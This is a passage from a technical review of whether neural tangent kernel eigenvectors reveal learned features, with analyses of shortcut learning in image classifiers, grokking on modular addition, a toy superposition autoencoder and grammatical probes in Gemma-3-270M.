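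A recognisable picture is weaker evidence about the eigenvector than it appears, because the picture also depends on how the network's tangent features respond to small changes in the pixels. Adversarial training alters that response. Two networks could therefore have the same eigenvector, a list of 500 numbers with one per image, and still produce different pictures. A noisy picture from a standard network does not show that the eigenvector is meaningless. It could sort the 500 images neatly by class, as the top eigenfunctions of trained classifiers often do, and still produce noise when someone optimises pixels against it.

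The images may also be specific to one network. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s whose initial weights were drawn at random from different distributions. The networks reached similar accuracy and their kernels changed on a similar schedule, but the final kernels differed.

### Shortcuts with large eigenvalues

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in general, such as a water background in photographs of waterbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses a linear network to explain why shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues.

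In the model, the inputs form clusters. Cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data and has mean μₖ, and s is the average variance within clusters in any one direction. The kernel of an infinitely wide linear network is proportional to x·x̃, so its eigenfunctions are linear functions of the input. If the cluster means are perpendicular, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, which points along its mean and has the eigenvalue

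λₖ = s + πₖ|μₖ|².

Images that contain the shortcut make up most of a biased training set, so their clusters have the largest shares and the largest eigenvalues. The network learns those directions first. If it then trains to the best possible fit under squared loss, the size of its coefficient along direction k is

|wₖ| = πₖ|μₖ| / (s + πₖ|μₖ|²).

For example, if two clusters have opposite labels, means of length 1 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and s = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network learns the common cluster's direction five times as fast. The final coefficients are 0.9 and 0.5, so the common cluster also has more influence on the decision. If s is 0.001, the ratio of the eigenvalues rises to about nine, but the coefficients become 0.999 and 0.990. The eigenvalues then indicate the order of learning but give almost no information about the trained function. Longer means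 raise the eigenvalue but can lower the coefficient, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The formula for λₖ does not include the labels, so a valid feature present in 90% of the images would get the same eigenvalue as an equally common misleading one.

To study nonlinear networks, the study used a small convolutional network and drew components as Tsilivis and Kempe did. On handwritten digits with a small patch added mostly to one class, the components with large eigenvalues responded to the patch. On bird photographs, they responded to the background. On portraits labelled by hair colour, they responded more to the edges of the face or the background than to the hair.

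The study also measured kernel-target alignment with both the true labels and "shortcut labels". On digits whose colour matched the class 95% of the time, alignment after 1,000 training steps was about 0.10 higher with the colour than with the true class. On the bird photographs and portraits, the difference was only about 0.02, and the comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose those shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. A trained network's outputs tend to lie in the kernel's top eigenspace, so labels that imitate the outputs will align well with the kernel.

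A comparison on photographs of cats and dogs is more convincing. In the training set, most cats were dark and most dogs were light. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the kernel aligned better with the shortcut labels than with the true classes in the early and late phases of training, and the network's predictions relied on colour. In a copy pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes cats and dogs, the kernel aligned better with the true classes throughout, and the predictions followed those classes more closely.

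Alignment can also fail to reveal a shortcut. When the researchers shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, its test predictions followed the background more closely than the true classes, but its kernel was less aligned with the background labels than with the true labels throughout. Most of the birds were land birds, and the network had first learned to predict "land bird" for every image. The true labels were closer to that uniform prediction than the background labels were, which raised their alignment score. Centring the kernel would remove this uniform pattern, but the study used the uncentred score.

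A large eigenvalue thus marks a pattern that the network can learn fast. The pattern may be wrong for the task, as with the water behind the birds, and it may still be robust, since changing each pixel by 3% does not replace a water background with a land one. A person may also be unable to recognise it. The top eigenvectors of a standard ResNet-18 mostly gave uninterpretable pictures, even though its kernel supported 85% accuracy.

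### Removing components

Almost all of this evidence about single eigenvectors is correlational. Loo and colleagues intervened, but they replaced the whole kernel. The shortcut study varied the data. For example, enlarging the patch on the digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels raised the kernel's alignment with the patch.

Tsilivis and Kempe came closest to intervening on eigenvectors. They ranked the components of an infinite-width kernel by robustness, then rebuilt the predictor from only the r most robust ones. For cars and aeroplanes, keeping a moderate number of components gave some robustness, and keeping more reduced it. For the ten MNIST digits, no choice of r gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. One possible reason is that the sum of the components may not withstand an attack even if each component withstands an attack aimed at it alone.

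Removing eigenvectors therefore changed the behaviour of a kernel machine, whose prediction is by definition the sum of its components. None of these studies removed or altered an eigenvector's contribution inside a trained network and then observed a change in the network's behaviour.

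## Kernel eigenvectors and the known algorithm for modular addition

Modular addition is easier to study than image classification because researchers have written explicit formulas for the algorithm that small networks learn. They can compare the kernel eigenvectors with the patterns this algorithm uses. Nobody has a full description of how an image network classifies photographs, so researchers don't know in advance which patterns its eigenvectors should match.

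### The task and its solution

The task is to add two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after division by p. With p = 29, for example, 20 + 15 gives 6. The network trains on some of the 29² = 841 pairs and is tested on the rest. In 2022, Power and colleagues found that networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, which means that they fit the training pairs early but answer the held-out pairs correctly only much later.

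Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on 70% of the pairs, using squared loss and AdamW. The input has 58 entries, all zero except for one 1 that marks a and another that marks b. Each hidden unit adds its weight for a to its weight for b and squares the result. Each of the 29 outputs, one per possible answer, is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed at 0% well after the network had fitted the training pairs, then rose to 100% around epoch 90.

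Gromov (2023) worked out the weights of such a network after grokking. Every hidden unit has a frequency k and two random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and its weights are waves:

- its weight for the input a is cos(2πka/p + φ₁);
- its weight for the input b is cos(2πkb/p + φ₂);
- its weight for the answer q is cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂).

If A and B stand for the angles in the two input weights, the unit computes

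(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

The term cos(A + B) depends on the inputs only through a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives ½ cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p), which has no phase, plus a term that still has a random phase. When an output adds up many units, all the terms with random phases cancel, leaving a sum of cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p) over the frequencies. Frequencies above 14 repeat the lower ones. With frequencies 1 to 14 weighted equally, the sum is 14 for the correct answer and −½ for every other answer.

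The term cos(A − B) is as large as cos(A + B), so the hidden layer contains waves in a − b as strong as the waves in a + b. The waves in a − b cancel in the outputs.

### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors

After training, Lin computed the kernel on all the pairs, averaged over the 29 outputs. Its spectrum had two blocks of 56 eigenvalues, each ending in a sharp drop. Lin compared the span of each block with four families of waves, which are functions of a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has 28 dimensions, a cosine and a sine for each of the 14 frequencies, so the overlap score runs from 0 to 28.

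| | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with larger eigenvalues | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Block with smaller eigenvalues | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

The block with larger eigenvalues also contains the waves in b, so we can call it the input block. The other block also contains the waves in a − b, so we can call it the sum-and-difference block. Random vectors score close to the level expected by chance, 56 × 28/841 = 1.86.

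These scores are not specific to waves, because the 28 waves in the input a span every function of a that averages to zero. For instance, a detector for "a is 7" is a combination of these waves once its average is subtracted. Any other basis for the same functions would get the same score, so a score of 27.54 means that the input block contains almost all functions of a alone, whether or not the network represents a by waves.

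The same applies to the waves in a + b, which span every zero-average function of the correct answer. A score of 26.53 therefore means that the kernel is strongly aligned with the labels, like the kernels of trained image classifiers. The waves in a − b are more revealing because alignment with the labels gives no reason to expect them, but the squaring step in the known algorithm produces them. They also show that an eigenvector can match a real property of the hidden layer that the network does not use to produce its answers.

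### The input block exists before training

Lin found the input block at initialisation too, and traced it to the part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights. For one output, this part is

K₁(x, x̃) = 4 (x·x̃) Σ vᵣ² hᵣ(x) hᵣ(x̃)

where hᵣ is what unit r computes before squaring and vᵣ is its output weight. The factor x·x̃ counts how many numbers two pairs have in common: 2 if they are the same pair, 1 if they share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. Whatever the weights are, pairs that share neither number have a kernel entry of zero. Because the random weights treat all values of a and b alike, the kernel hardly changes when every a or every b shifts by one. Waves in a and in b are approximate eigenvectors of any kernel with this symmetry.

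In a very wide network with independent random weights, hᵣ(x) and hᵣ(x̃) are correlated only through the weights they share, so the sum over units is proportional to x·x̃. The kernel is then proportional to (x·x̃)², which has entries of 4, 1 and 0. At p = 29, the eigenvalues of this matrix are 60 for the constant pattern, 31 for the 56 patterns that depend on a alone or b alone, and 2 for the other 784.

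The same calculation works for the weights in Gromov's formulas if all 14 frequencies are equally common and many units share each one. In the table, each column is scaled so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1:

| Patterns | Number | Layer 1 before training | Layer 1 after grokking | Both layers after grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 30 | 28 | 434 |
| Functions of a alone or b alone | 56 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
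| Functions of a + b or a − b | 56 | 1 | 1 | 8.3 |
| All others | 728 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column reproduces Lin's two blocks in the right order. The layer-1 kernel is nearly the same before and after training, even though the weights change from random numbers to waves. The input block comes from how the task encodes its inputs. A network about to be trained on a random table of answers would start with the same block, so its presence after training is not evidence of learning. Only the sum-and-difference block separates from the rest because of training.

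Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from the kernel at initialisation. The calculation supports a weaker claim, that the initial kernel favours functions of a single input. It gives all 56 of these functions the same eigenvalue, so it does not favour waves over other functions of a or b.

### Rotating the eigenvectors to single frequencies

Because the eigenvalues within a block are almost tied, the solver returns an arbitrary mixture of frequencies in each eigenvector. When Lin plotted individual eigenvectors from the input block against individual frequencies, no one-to-one match appeared. To find one, Lin rotated the eigenvectors within the block in two steps:

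1. Measure how much a pattern v changes when a increases by one, using the sum of (v(a, b) − v(a + 1, b))² over all pairs, and sort the directions in the block from smoothest to roughest. Functions of b alone come first, because they do not change with a. The waves in a follow in order of frequency.
2. Take the smoother half of the directions and sort them in the same way by how much they change with b.

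The rotated directions matched single frequencies one to one. A similar procedure worked approximately for the sum-and-difference block, using diagonal steps through the table of pairs.

The rotation is convenient for labeling the directions, but it cannot show that the network uses waves. On a cycle of 29 numbers, the patterns this smoothness measure picks out are always waves. The procedure returns waves when applied to the space of all functions of a, even if that space comes from an untrained network.

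This also limits a further test, in which Lin started from random inputs and adjusted them to maximise the score for one rotated direction. When the direction matched frequency k in b, the input developed k peaks across the entries for b. Lin proposes this as a way to find what an eigenvector means without knowing the algorithm. The test recovered the right frequency, but the rotation had already separated the frequencies.

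### When the sum-and-difference block forms

In the current version of the paper, revised in May 2026, Lin tracks the overlap between the kernel's eigenvectors and the waves in a + b through training. The overlap rises smoothly, and fastest between about epochs 75 and 100, near the onset of grokking. An earlier version emphasized the eigenvalues. The drop in eigenvalues at the end of the sum-and-difference block was absent before grokking and appeared as held-out accuracy rose, and Lin proposed using it to detect sudden changes in what a network has learned. Networks with p = 19, 23 and 31 gave the same result. Even in that version, the eigenvectors began to match the waves well before the transition and continued to match them afterwards.

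The two descriptions are compatible. In the wide-network calculation, functions of a + b initially have the same eigenvalue as hundreds of other patterns, so the solver returns eigenvectors that mix them all. As the eigenvalues for functions of a + b move away from the rest, their eigenvectors separate from the mixture, but a visible gap appears only once all 56 of these eigenvalues are well separated from the others.

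Some of the early overlap may come from memorised answers, because the kernel covers training pairs as well as held-out ones. If 28 eigenvectors reproduced the functions of the answer on the training pairs and were zero elsewhere, they would score about 0.7 × 28 = 19.6, even though the network had learned nothing about the held-out pairs. A score computed only on held-out pairs would better measure progress towards the general solution.

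### A Transformer that uses two frequencies

Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer Transformer solves modular addition using waves at only a few "key" frequencies, which differ from run to run. This allows a stricter test, because the kernel eigenvectors must match those particular frequencies. Lin trained such a Transformer with p = 29 on half of the pairs and identified its key frequencies, 1 and 12, from the weights that encode the inputs. Because some layers had far larger gradients than others, Lin computed a separate kernel for each layer.

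With two key frequencies, each family of waves has four dimensions. The family for the separate inputs consists of cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p) and the corresponding sum of sines, for each key frequency k.

| Layer | Eigenvectors | Matching family | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output weights) | 1–5 | separate inputs | 3.86 |
| Hidden layer, input weights | 1–5 | separate inputs | 3.89 |
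| Hidden layer, output weights | 1–5 | separate inputs | 3.90 |
| Hidden layer, output weights | 6–9 | sum | 3.94 |
| Final layer | 1–5 | sum | 3.97 |
| Final layer | 6–9 | separate inputs | 3.92 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. Alignment with the labels alone would not explain these results either, since five directions drawn at random from all the functions of the answer would score only about 0.7 with the four waves at the key frequencies. These results are the study's best evidence that eigenvectors can match the particular features a network has learned. The order of the families also fits the known algorithm, in which the hidden layer combines waves in a and b into waves in their sum.

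For two of the layers, the tangent kernel adds little to principal component analysis of the activations. The final layer's kernel for one output consists of inner products of activations, as in other networks, and Lin shows that the same is true, up to scale, of the kernel for the hidden layer's output weights. The eigenvectors of both kernels are therefore the principal components of the uncentred activations, which can be found without computing gradients.

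Lin repeated the experiment with four other random seeds and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs. The leading eigenvectors of the final layer again matched the sum waves best, but the match was less complete in runs that generalised less well. They scored 99% of the maximum in the run with 100% test accuracy, 80% in the run with 96.9%, 71% in the run with 91.9% and 55% in the run with 67.0%. The main run had sharp gaps in its spectrum, but not every new seed produced them. Lin suspects that some runs had not converged. Without a gap, the spectrum does not show how many eigenvectors to keep. Lin chose the number using the key frequencies, which someone studying an unknown algorithm would not have.

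Like most of the evidence from image networks, these matches are correlational, as Lin notes.

### Grokking as a delayed move to rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network which groks first fits its training data with a nearly fixed kernel and changes that kernel only later. They develop the idea on a simpler task than modular addition. The inputs are random vectors with D coordinates, and the target is ½(β·x)², which has no linear part. The network is

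f(x) = (α/N) Σ (hᵢ + ½ε hᵢ²), with hᵢ = wᵢ·x.

The network's initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for almost all quadratic ones. For D = 100 and ε = 1, the network therefore learns linear functions 50 times as fast as most quadratic ones, although linear functions are useless for this target. Regression with the initial kernel would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that adapts its features needs far fewer. If the number of examples is between these two amounts, the network at first fits the training data largely with linear functions, and its test loss rises. The weights then turn towards β, kernel-target alignment increases and the test loss falls.

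α is the output scale that Chizat and colleagues used to induce lazy training. Raising it lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and lowering it removed the delay. A smaller ε, which makes the initial kernel less suitable, also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss. Mixing a small part of the final solution into the starting weights removed the early rise in test loss. These interventions are stronger evidence than a match in timing. The network also grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, while the total size of its weights grew. This contradicts the earlier view that grokking depends on the weights shrinking.

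Kumar and colleagues also used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as targets. With the top eigenvector as the target, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from the same amount of data.

Modular addition fits the part of this account about the initial kernel. For any fixed a, each answer occurs once as b varies, so the zero-average functions of the answer are orthogonal to the whole input block. The patterns that Lin's network can learn fastest at the start therefore contain none of the target. A very wide version of the network with its initial kernel frozen would do worse than random guessing, which would get 3.4% right. Apart from a common offset, training that version on one pair would change its output only for pairs that share a number with it. No training pair that shares a number with a held-out pair has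 the same answer, so training tends to lower the held-out pair's score for the correct answer. Lin's network itself got 0% right before it grokked.

Kumar and colleagues also used plain gradient descent to train a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units on modular addition with p = 23. This network grokked too, and α again controlled the delay. α also controlled the delay in the Transformer from Nanda and colleagues' work, but that network departed quickly from its linear approximation, long before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to weight decay and conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

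### Evidence of change before grokking

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, dispute the idea that features stay fixed until grokking begins. They trained fully connected networks and Transformers on modular addition with p = 113, on composing permutations of five objects, and on sparse parity, where the label depends on three of 40 binary inputs. They measured the critical dimension of the activations entering the final layer. This is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a random projection of the activations still has an even chance of letting a linear boundary separate two classes. This number falls as the classes become easier to separate.

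The critical dimension fell gradually in every combination of task and network. Roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples, and 5% to 50% on test examples, happened before held-out accuracy began to rise. Chou and colleagues conclude that the network improves its features throughout training, but more slowly than the final layer adapts to the training examples.

They also computed the centred alignment between the labels and the final layer's part of the tangent kernel. It was higher on training examples than on test examples, and the difference was typically largest after the network fitted its training data but before it grokked. This supports the suspicion that an early match with the labels can come partly from memorised examples. The difference was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok, but most of those runs also had more training data, which could have reduced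 it.

According to Chou and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already found that the distance between tangent kernels from different epochs changes noticeably before grokking. This contradicts a fixed kernel, but the distance doesn't measure whether the kernel moves closer to the solution. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) provides some evidence about direction, though it measures hidden representations instead of the kernel. In networks trained with a prior that matched the task's true structure, representations of held-out examples began to group by class thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. In networks trained with a shuffled prior of equal strength, the representations barely grouped by class until late in training.

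For these networks, the findings rule out a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the kernel stays fixed until test accuracy rises. Most were trained with AdamW and substantial weight decay, which Kumar and colleagues argue pushes a network out of lazy training. The findings do not conflict with the polynomial experiments, which used neither. They are also compatible with the weaker claim that grokking occurs when a network forms useful features much more slowly than it fits its training data.

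One of Chou and colleagues' own experiments supports that weaker claim. They varied an output scale β in the modular-addition Transformer, and training and test accuracy diverged once β exceeded 1. Their appendices are inconsistent about whether a large β makes training lazy or rich. If β multiplies the output and the learning rate is adjusted to match, the analysis by Chizat and colleagues implies that a larger β makes training lazier. In that case, lazier training again went with more grokking.

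The results on alignment differ more clearly. Kumar and colleagues saw alignment rise steadily, while Chou and colleagues saw this in some runs and a temporary fall in others. The examples of a fall that Chou and colleagues give come from permutation composition and sparse parity, and only one of the three sparse-parity Transformer runs clearly grokked. Kumar and colleagues measured the full kernel of their polynomial network, whereas Chou and colleagues measured only the final layer's contribution to the kernel.

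Alignment can also fall when other patterns grow, even if no useful features are lost. For example, if the final layer's kernel in Gromov's solution contained only functions of a + b, with equal eigenvalues, its centred alignment with the labels would be 1. In the idealised network at p = 29, the alignment is 0.69 because the hidden layer also contains functions of a − b, a and b, but the network still answers every pair correctly.

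Accuracy can jump suddenly even when the kernel changes gradually. In one of Kumar and colleagues' modular-arithmetic runs, training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss had fallen to about 0.06. The test loss fell to the same level between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy rose. The network gets an example right as soon as its output for the right answer exceeds all the others, so a steady improvement in the outputs can correct many answers within a short time.

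## Kernel eigenvectors and labelled features in an autoencoder and Gemma-3-270M

For modular addition, Lin could compare kernel eigenvectors with an algorithm that researchers had already worked out. No such algorithm is known for language models, so testing the eigenvectors there requires known features from another source. Lin tried the inputs of a toy autoencoder, which are known features by construction, and grammatical labels for text given to a small language model. The February 2026 version of the paper includes the autoencoder experiment, and the current version replaces it with the language model experiment.

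### Fifty features in a small autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store more features than they have hidden units. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The network compresses the list into m hidden units and then reconstructs it:

f(x) = ReLU(W′Wx + b)

where W has m rows and n columns, b is a list of n biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance. If most features are nonzero in every input, the network keeps only the m most important ones. If most are zero, it stores more than m by giving them overlapping directions in the hidden layer, which is called superposition.

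Lin used 50 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before, and 10 or 40 hidden units. The eigenvalues of the flattened kernel, which has a row for each combination of input and output, dropped sharply at two points. The position of one drop tracked the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the other came at 50. The top eigenvectors matched the features almost one to one, as measured by the absolute cosine similarity between an eigenvector and a feature's values over the data.

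A simplified case shows how such a match can arise. Suppose each input contains a single nonzero feature, and each output is positive only when its own feature is present. For two inputs that both contain feature k, with values xₖ and x̃ₖ, the weights W contribute 4|wₖ|² xₖx̃ₖ to the kernel entry at output k, where wₖ is column k of W. All entries between different features are zero. The kernel then has exactly 50 nonzero eigenvalues, and each eigenvector lists the values of one feature.

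An autoencoder is trained to output its input, so these features are also its targets. The match is therefore another case of a kernel aligning with its targets, as in the trained image classifiers. It does not show that eigenvectors can reveal intermediate features, which appear in neither the inputs nor the outputs. If a network reconstructs only some of the features, eigenvectors that match all 50 cannot describe what it has learned.

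### The rescaled kernel

The match to all the features appeared only after Lin rescaled the kernel by multiplying the gradients of output i by Iᵢ^(β/2), where Iᵢ is the feature's importance and β is an adjustable number. Lin tried several values of β and found the match at about 0.3.

Some rescaling is justified, because the kernel equation assumes the ordinary squared loss and this network was trained on a weighted one. The weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on outputs multiplied by √Iᵢ, which corresponds to β = 1. The rescaling weights the first feature more than the last by a factor of about 56,000 at β = 1 and about 27 at β = 0.3. The theory justifies using 1 but not 0.3, and picking 0.3 by looking for the best match requires already knowing the features.

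The rescaling can also produce a one-to-one match by itself. In the simplified case, it multiplies feature k's eigenvalue by Iₖ^β. If all features were equally common and had columns of equal length, their eigenvalues would be tied at β = 0, and the solver would return arbitrary mixtures of features. Any β above zero would break the ties and give a perfect match, even though the network had not changed. Comparing the span of the top 50 eigenvectors with the features would avoid this problem.

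### Eigenvectors without the full kernel

Gemma-3-270M is a small language model from Google, with 170 million weights for its vocabulary and 100 million for its transformer blocks (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*). The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model outputs a score for each as a possible next token.

For 1,024 texts with one prediction each, the flattened kernel would have about 262 million rows and as many columns. At four bytes per entry, it would need about 275 petabytes of storage. The Jacobian J for all the weights would be about as large.

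Lin therefore used Lanczos iteration, which finds the top eigenvectors of a matrix without storing the matrix. The method only has to multiply the kernel by a vector v, and since K = JJ′, this takes two passes through the network. Starting from a random v, each round has three steps:

1. Compute J′v. This is the gradient of the weighted sum Σ vᵢfᵢ of the outputs, so one backward pass gives it. It has one number per weight.
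2. Compute J(J′v), the rate at which each output changes as the weights move along J′v. A forward pass can calculate this together with the outputs.
3. Subtract the components along all earlier vectors, scale the result to length 1 and use it as the next v.

After k rounds there are k perpendicular vectors. Restricting the kernel to their span gives a small k × k matrix whose largest eigenvalues and corresponding eigenvectors approximate those of the full kernel. This works because each multiplication by K enlarges the components with the largest eigenvalues most. After ten multiplications, a component with eigenvalue 5 has grown nearly 10 million times as much as one with eigenvalue 1. A vector with 262 million entries takes about a gigabyte, so memory is no longer an obstacle.

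Tied eigenvalues remain a problem because, in exact arithmetic, a single starting vector yields only one eigenvector from each tied group. Nearly tied eigenvalues take many iterations to separate, so the span of the top 25 directions may be less certain when the 25th and 26th eigenvalues are close.

### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

The texts were 1,024 windows of 64 tokens from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each window was labelled automatically with the part of speech of the next word and properties such as number and tense. Lin computed the top 25 kernel directions for each of the model's 18 layers, 450 in total. For each grammatical feature, Lin chose the best direction on one half of the windows and scored it on the other half. The baseline was the same number of principal components of the model's activations, the directions in which the activations vary most.

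Each direction's score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen window with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen window without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Splitting the data was necessary because there were so many candidates. If a feature occurred in 15 of 512 windows, the best of 450 random directions would typically reach an AUROC above 0.7 on the windows used to choose it, but only about 0.5 on the other half.

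Kernel directions did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 features. Lin repeated the comparison on three more random draws of windows. In this table, each cell gives the AUROC of the best kernel direction, then that of the best principal component:

| Feature of the next word | Main draw | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 / 0.964 | 0.969 / 0.930 | 0.966 / 0.905 | 0.959 / 0.896 |
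| Plural | 0.799 / 0.718 | 0.819 / 0.781 | 0.848 / 0.758 | 0.820 / 0.839 |
| Third person | 0.841 / 0.859 | 0.798 / 0.762 | 0.759 / 0.784 | 0.826 / 0.821 |
| Features where the kernel did better | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 11 of 13 |

The kernel direction consistently separated nouns from non-nouns better than the principal component did. In the main draw, it put 0.6% of the noun and non-noun pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.6% for the principal component. For third person, neither method was reliably better.

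Some of these differences are well within sampling error. Lin dropped properties such as tense and number from a draw if they had fewer than 30 examples. A property with 30 examples would have about 15 in the scoring half, and an AUROC near 0.8 would then have a standard error of about 0.07. The features also overlap. A past-tense verb counts towards "verb", "past tense" and "finite verb", so 13 wins out of 14 are not 13 independent results. Even so, the kernel did better in 49 of the 55 comparisons across the four draws, which is good evidence of a real advantage on this model and this kind of text.

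### The next word is the training target

It is less clear what that advantage means, because the labels give the part of speech of the next word, which is a coarse version of what the model is trained to predict. As in the autoencoder, the "features" are therefore closely tied to the training targets, and we would expect a trained kernel to align with them.

The kernel's structure also favours properties that affect the output. Consider a weight matrix that receives activations h and passes its result to the rest of the network. At a single position in the text, its contribution to the kernel is

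(h·h̃)(δ·δ̃)

where δ is the gradient of an output with respect to the matrix's result, and the tilde marks the second text. With several positions, the contribution is a sum of such products over pairs of positions. Principal components use only the first factor. The second factor gives more weight to activations that influence the prediction. For example, two texts might have very similar activations, but if later layers process them so differently that their gradients are perpendicular, their kernel entry is zero.

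In the three repeat draws, the best kernel direction for every feature came from layers 11 to 17, where information about the next word should be strongest. This fits the concern about the labels, but it would also occur if the model computed the grammar of the next word in those layers and the kernel reflected that computation.

Simple cues could also explain part of the scores. Many of the example windows in Lin's appendix end after "the" or "her", where a noun usually follows. If a direction detected only such words, and they came before 60% of the nouns and 2% of the other words, its AUROC for nouns would be 0.79. To reach 0.994, the cue would have to come before nearly all the nouns, but many of the other features scored around 0.8. Such a detector would help predict nouns, but calling it a noun feature would be misleading because it would be a shortcut, like the bird classifiers' background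 patterns.

Labels for an earlier word in the window would make a stricter test, because they are less closely tied to the output. Another useful baseline would be the total probability that the model assigns to nouns. A kernel direction that did no better than this baseline would add little to what the model's outputs already show.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* also connects a pretrained language model's kernel with tasks people care about. Lin cites its finding that regression with this kernel tracks the results of fine-tuning on some of the 14 language tasks it covers, and notes that the study does not claim that the kernel reproduces the full model. Training often followed the kernel description when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word, so these tasks, too, were close to what the model had learned to predict. The tests also use the kernel as a whole,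 so they give little evidence about whether any single eigenvector has a recognisable meaning.

### Sparse autoencoders as a baseline

Principal components are a weak baseline for interpretability research, which more often uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns to write a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set, with nonnegative coefficients. These directions, called latents, need not be perpendicular, so there can be many more of them than the layer has dimensions. Principal components and kernel eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so they are poorly suited to properties that overlap, such as "verb" and "past tense".

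When Lin first shared the toy results online, Lin called them preliminary and hoped they were not a fluke of the toy models. A commenter was excited to see a different kind of method recover known features, but didn't see how it fit with SAEs, which also work in some cases. The Gemma experiment makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't include an SAE, so it is still unclear how the two methods relate.

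The comparison could use existing SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 270M, each with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Even the smaller size would give about 290,000 latents over 18 layers, roughly 640 times the kernel's 450 candidates. With only 512 windows for choosing among them, many latents would match the grammar labels by chance, and the chosen ones might fail on the other half for that reason alone. A fair test would need more windows, or the same number of SAE and kernel candidates, chosen without the grammar labels.

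### Matching a feature and using it

None of these comparisons shows that the model uses the matched directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured how much matching and use can differ for SAEs, in the same type of toy autoencoder that Lin studied. The autoencoder had 32 features and 8 hidden units, and it represented 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs on its hidden activations and counted a feature as found if at least one latent's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with the feature's direction.

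Bal then removed each matched latent and measured the effect on the output. In a well-trained SAE, removal had no effect for 2 of the 22 features, because the latent was never active when its feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the same was true of 17. Some of these latents had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1.

Superposition explains some of these failures. The autoencoder often stores two features in exactly opposite directions. A latent along that line matches both features apart from sign, but its coefficient can't be negative, so it is active for only one of them. Bal found five such pairs in which the latent could not detect the second feature, although adding or subtracting its direction still controlled that feature's output. So a failed removal test does not prove that a direction has no influence on the output.

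The failure rates do not apply to kernel eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern over the data, so if it closely matches a feature, its values must vary with that feature. However, the model could still compute the pattern without using it for its answer, as happened with the waves in a − b in modular addition.

Bal also tested a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a match, and one of those failed the removal test. A handful of latents were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A similar check on Gemma would show whether the 14 grammatical features had 14 different kernel directions or shared a few.

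To test whether the model uses an eigenvector, one could find the direction in a layer's activations that best reproduces the eigenvector's values, remove that direction while the model runs, and measure whether the model gets worse at predicting nouns. Removing random directions of similar size would show how much damage to expect by chance. This test is more informative than moving the weights a small distance along J′u, where u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Moving the weights this way changes the outputs in proportion to JJ′u = λu, so the outputs shift in the pattern u for every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue in any network, trained or not.

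### Following the directions through pretraining

Lin analysed a single finished checkpoint of Gemma-3-270M, so the experiment cannot show when the grammatical directions appeared or whether training produced them. In modular addition, half of the striking structure in the final kernel was already present in the untrained network, and text has regularities that could also shape an untrained network's kernel.

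Repeating the method at different points in pretraining requires saved checkpoints. Lacombe and Kenealy announced a pretrained checkpoint and an instruction-tuned model of Gemma-3-270M but mention no intermediate ones. The Pythia models are a better choice because their developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) tested a related calculation on pretrained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights. They also released software that uses matrix-vector products, as Lanczos iteration does. Their kernel describes how a training step changes all of a network's internal variables, including those between the layers, but they don't study how the kernel itself changes over a training run.

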